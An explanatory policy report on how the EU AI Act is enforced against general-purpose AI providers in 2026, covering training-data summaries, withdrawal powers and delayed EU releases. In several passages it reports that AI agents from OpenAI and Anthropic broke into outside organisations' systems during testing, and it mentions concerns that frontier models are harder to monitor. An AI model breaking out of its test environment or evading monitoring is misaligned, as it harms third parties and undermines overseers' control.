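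In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply. The company's signature is fairly strong evidence that it now thinks it can, since it would have been foolish to volunteer for detailed commitments that its engineers considered impossible, especially when Meta had shown that a large company could decline. The signature does not show whether OpenAI and the others keep to those commitments.

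### How far providers comply

Outsiders can check only a small part of this, because most of the information, except the public training summary, goes to officials and business customers. On 7 August 2026, days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, a research group at Trinity College Dublin published a count of these summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group found 39 summaries and thought that another 20 models should have had one but did not, excluding older models with a 2027 deadline.

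The published summaries were mediocre. The researchers graded 38 of them, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many were hard to find, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The template asks for the internet domains that a company's own software has crawled, but no provider named specific websites.

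In May 2023, Bjarnason predicted that GPT-4 would end up banned because publishing a summary of its training data would invite lawsuits from copyright holders. The final Act made the duty somewhat easier by requiring a summary of training content in general, whereas Parliament's version specifically covered copyrighted material. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all since published summaries, but the AI Accountability Lab found that none of them mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The companies seem to have dealt with the legal danger Bjarnason identified by publishing very little detail, without having to leave the market.

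The grades are the researchers' own judgement of what the law requires, and the Commission may be more lenient. Some of the 20 gaps may also be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may not owe a second one if it built Sol from Luna without changing it much. The AI Accountability Lab had a stronger case on Chinese providers, because it could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models.

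## When frontier models have been kept from Europeans, and when the EU could remove one

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider that ignores its duties for general-purpose models to withdraw a model from the European market, and to fine the provider if it refuses. This power is the part of the ban claim that has a basis in law, and journalists sometimes call it a ban. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) said companies must deal with risks "under threat of massive fines or even bans".

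### From a request for information to a withdrawal

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly severe powers. The Commission can ask a provider for information, examine the model, and then ask the provider to act. The AI Office carries out much of this work.

*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation a provider must keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and a warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

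If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside specialists and request access through an API or to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, also allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may have to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests.

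Article 93 gives the Commission the power to remove a model. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with the basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restricting a model could mean limiting who may use it. Withdrawing it means no longer offering it, and recalling it also means taking it away from customers who already have it. A recall is easy when the model runs on the provider's own computers, but close to impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

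At each of these stages the AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation where the provider can explain its testing and safeguards. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, a company could promise to cut a model's internet access until it fixed a safety problem, and Europeans would keep using the model in the meantime.

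The Commission does not have to take every step in order. Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court if a smaller measure would have worked.

A provider that refuses such a request can be fined. Under *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving bad information, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. It must first show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

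### How a withdrawal differs from a ban in advance

No provider needs the Commission's permission to release a model in the EU. The Commission can ask for a model's removal only after finding a problem with that model or with how its provider manages it. The provider can usually fix the problem and keep selling the model. A ban on frontier models would instead prohibit them because of their capability, and providers could not avoid it through documentation or testing.

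The Commission will have little to hold against GPT-4 until the grace period for older models ends in August 2027.

Under the July rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding of infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach but the Commission has not yet investigated fully.

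This is the closest the EU comes to banning a model in advance, because the wording seems broad enough to cover a model the provider has not yet released. The order would still apply to only one model, and the Commission would have to identify a duty that the provider appeared to have broken. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim orders, so a provider that received one would probably ask the EU's courts whether the Commission was entitled to create this power in procedural rules.

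### The first requests for information

The Commission used the first of its new powers within weeks. On 31 July, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that officials were already talking to both companies, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

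In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

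On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December. Such proceedings can end in a fine. The Commission does not need to open them before requesting a withdrawal, so news of an investigation would not mean that it was about to remove a model.

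A withdrawal seems unlikely soon. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also suggests a slow start. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Some people want the Commission to move faster this time. An open letter from three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to support every stage of enforcement, up to market removal and fines.

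### The dispute over models still in testing

The break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent that gets into another company's network has plainly reached the real world, but the drafters wrote the phrase for planned trials, and the companies did not intend their agents to escape.

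The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier test incident, in May. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

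Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation, and its central concepts are placing something on the market and putting it into service. His point is strongest for a model that its provider never releases, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that is not on the market. The Commission has a stronger case if the provider later sells the model in Europe. The provider then has to assess the model's systemic risks, and it could hardly leave out an escape during testing.

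The power to withdraw a model may also be a poor remedy for such incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but warned that a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and switched to another. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act with Tudorache, thinks the law is strong enough but that the AI Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing to use it.

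The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model that is already on sale, whichever side is right about testing.

### How often companies have held models back

Companies have chosen to release some models late in the EU and not to release others there at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the best evidence on how often this happens and why. The report covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and uses public sources to identify the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

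Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26), so the report's total of 68 cases seems to count the two markets separately. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. Meta held back the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

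Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model. The researchers report one such delay in the EU, for Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic opened its web app to Europeans 71 days late, when Opus ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. Software developers in the EU could use Opus through the API from the same day as Americans, although the Technomancers post had predicted that Europeans would lose API access.

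The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text-only models. The barriers were greater in the EU than in the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think this is likely because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

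The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies often cite the Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, when they bring products to Europe late. These explanations are weak evidence of the cause, since blaming a regulator is easier than admitting that a product is not ready. The researchers could not fully avoid this problem, because they also had to rely on public sources.

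The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied in only the last ten months of the researchers' eight-year dataset, and the Commission could not enforce them during that time. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers in future.

The eight-year totals are therefore weak evidence about the AI Act. The most recent months, January to May 2026, are more informative because the duties already applied. During that period, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU. If the duties alone were enough to drive companies away, some sign of it should have appeared by then. The figures cannot show how companies will behave now that they risk fines.

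### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024, Meta announced that the EU would not get its next multimodal Llama model, which could interpret images as well as text. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, which could easily be read as a reference to the AI Act, then about to enter into force.

Meta's dispute was about data protection. A month earlier, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked it to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still intended to release the new model in the UK, and complained that EU regulators were taking longer to interpret the law. This fits GovAI's explanation for the gap between the two markets.

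The licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models, released that September, excluded individuals and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models, and developers could download the text-only versions. Meta put the same exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025, four months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Meta later refused to sign the Code of Practice, which made it even easier to mistake the earlier decisions for a response to the Act.

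### OpenAI's voice mode

In September 2024, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users outside the EU an "advanced" voice mode that could respond to a speaker's tone. Some people attributed the EU's exclusion to Article 5 of the AI Act, which forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education. The theory sounded plausible because software that responds to tone might well infer emotion.

The dates don't support the idea that the prohibition delayed the feature. OpenAI launched the feature in the EU in October 2024, and the prohibition did not apply until 2 February 2025. It would have made little sense to hold the feature back because of the rule and then release it about three months before the rule took effect. OpenAI also initially withheld the feature from the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply. Article 5 would have covered only part of the feature's use anyway, since most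 people do not talk to ChatGPT in a classroom or at the request of an employer.

Data protection is a more likely explanation, since GovAI found that audio features faced greater barriers than text. But the timing cannot prove it, and OpenAI may have had more than one reason.

### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, so most Europeans and most Americans could not use it. GovAI's researchers treated such "trusted-access" programmes separately from their count of delays, and mentioned OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as other examples. These programmes keep models from the general public everywhere because of possible misuse, not because of European law.

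European officials wanted more access to Mythos. Stan reported in July that the AI Office and its evaluators had struggled to get it. The Commission could not yet compel a provider to open a model for evaluation.

### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026, Europeans lost access to a frontier model because of a US government order. The export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide: Fable 5, which had been widely available, and Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. The order is not among GovAI's 68 cases because the data ended in May, but the researchers mentioned it in their summary and suggested that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.
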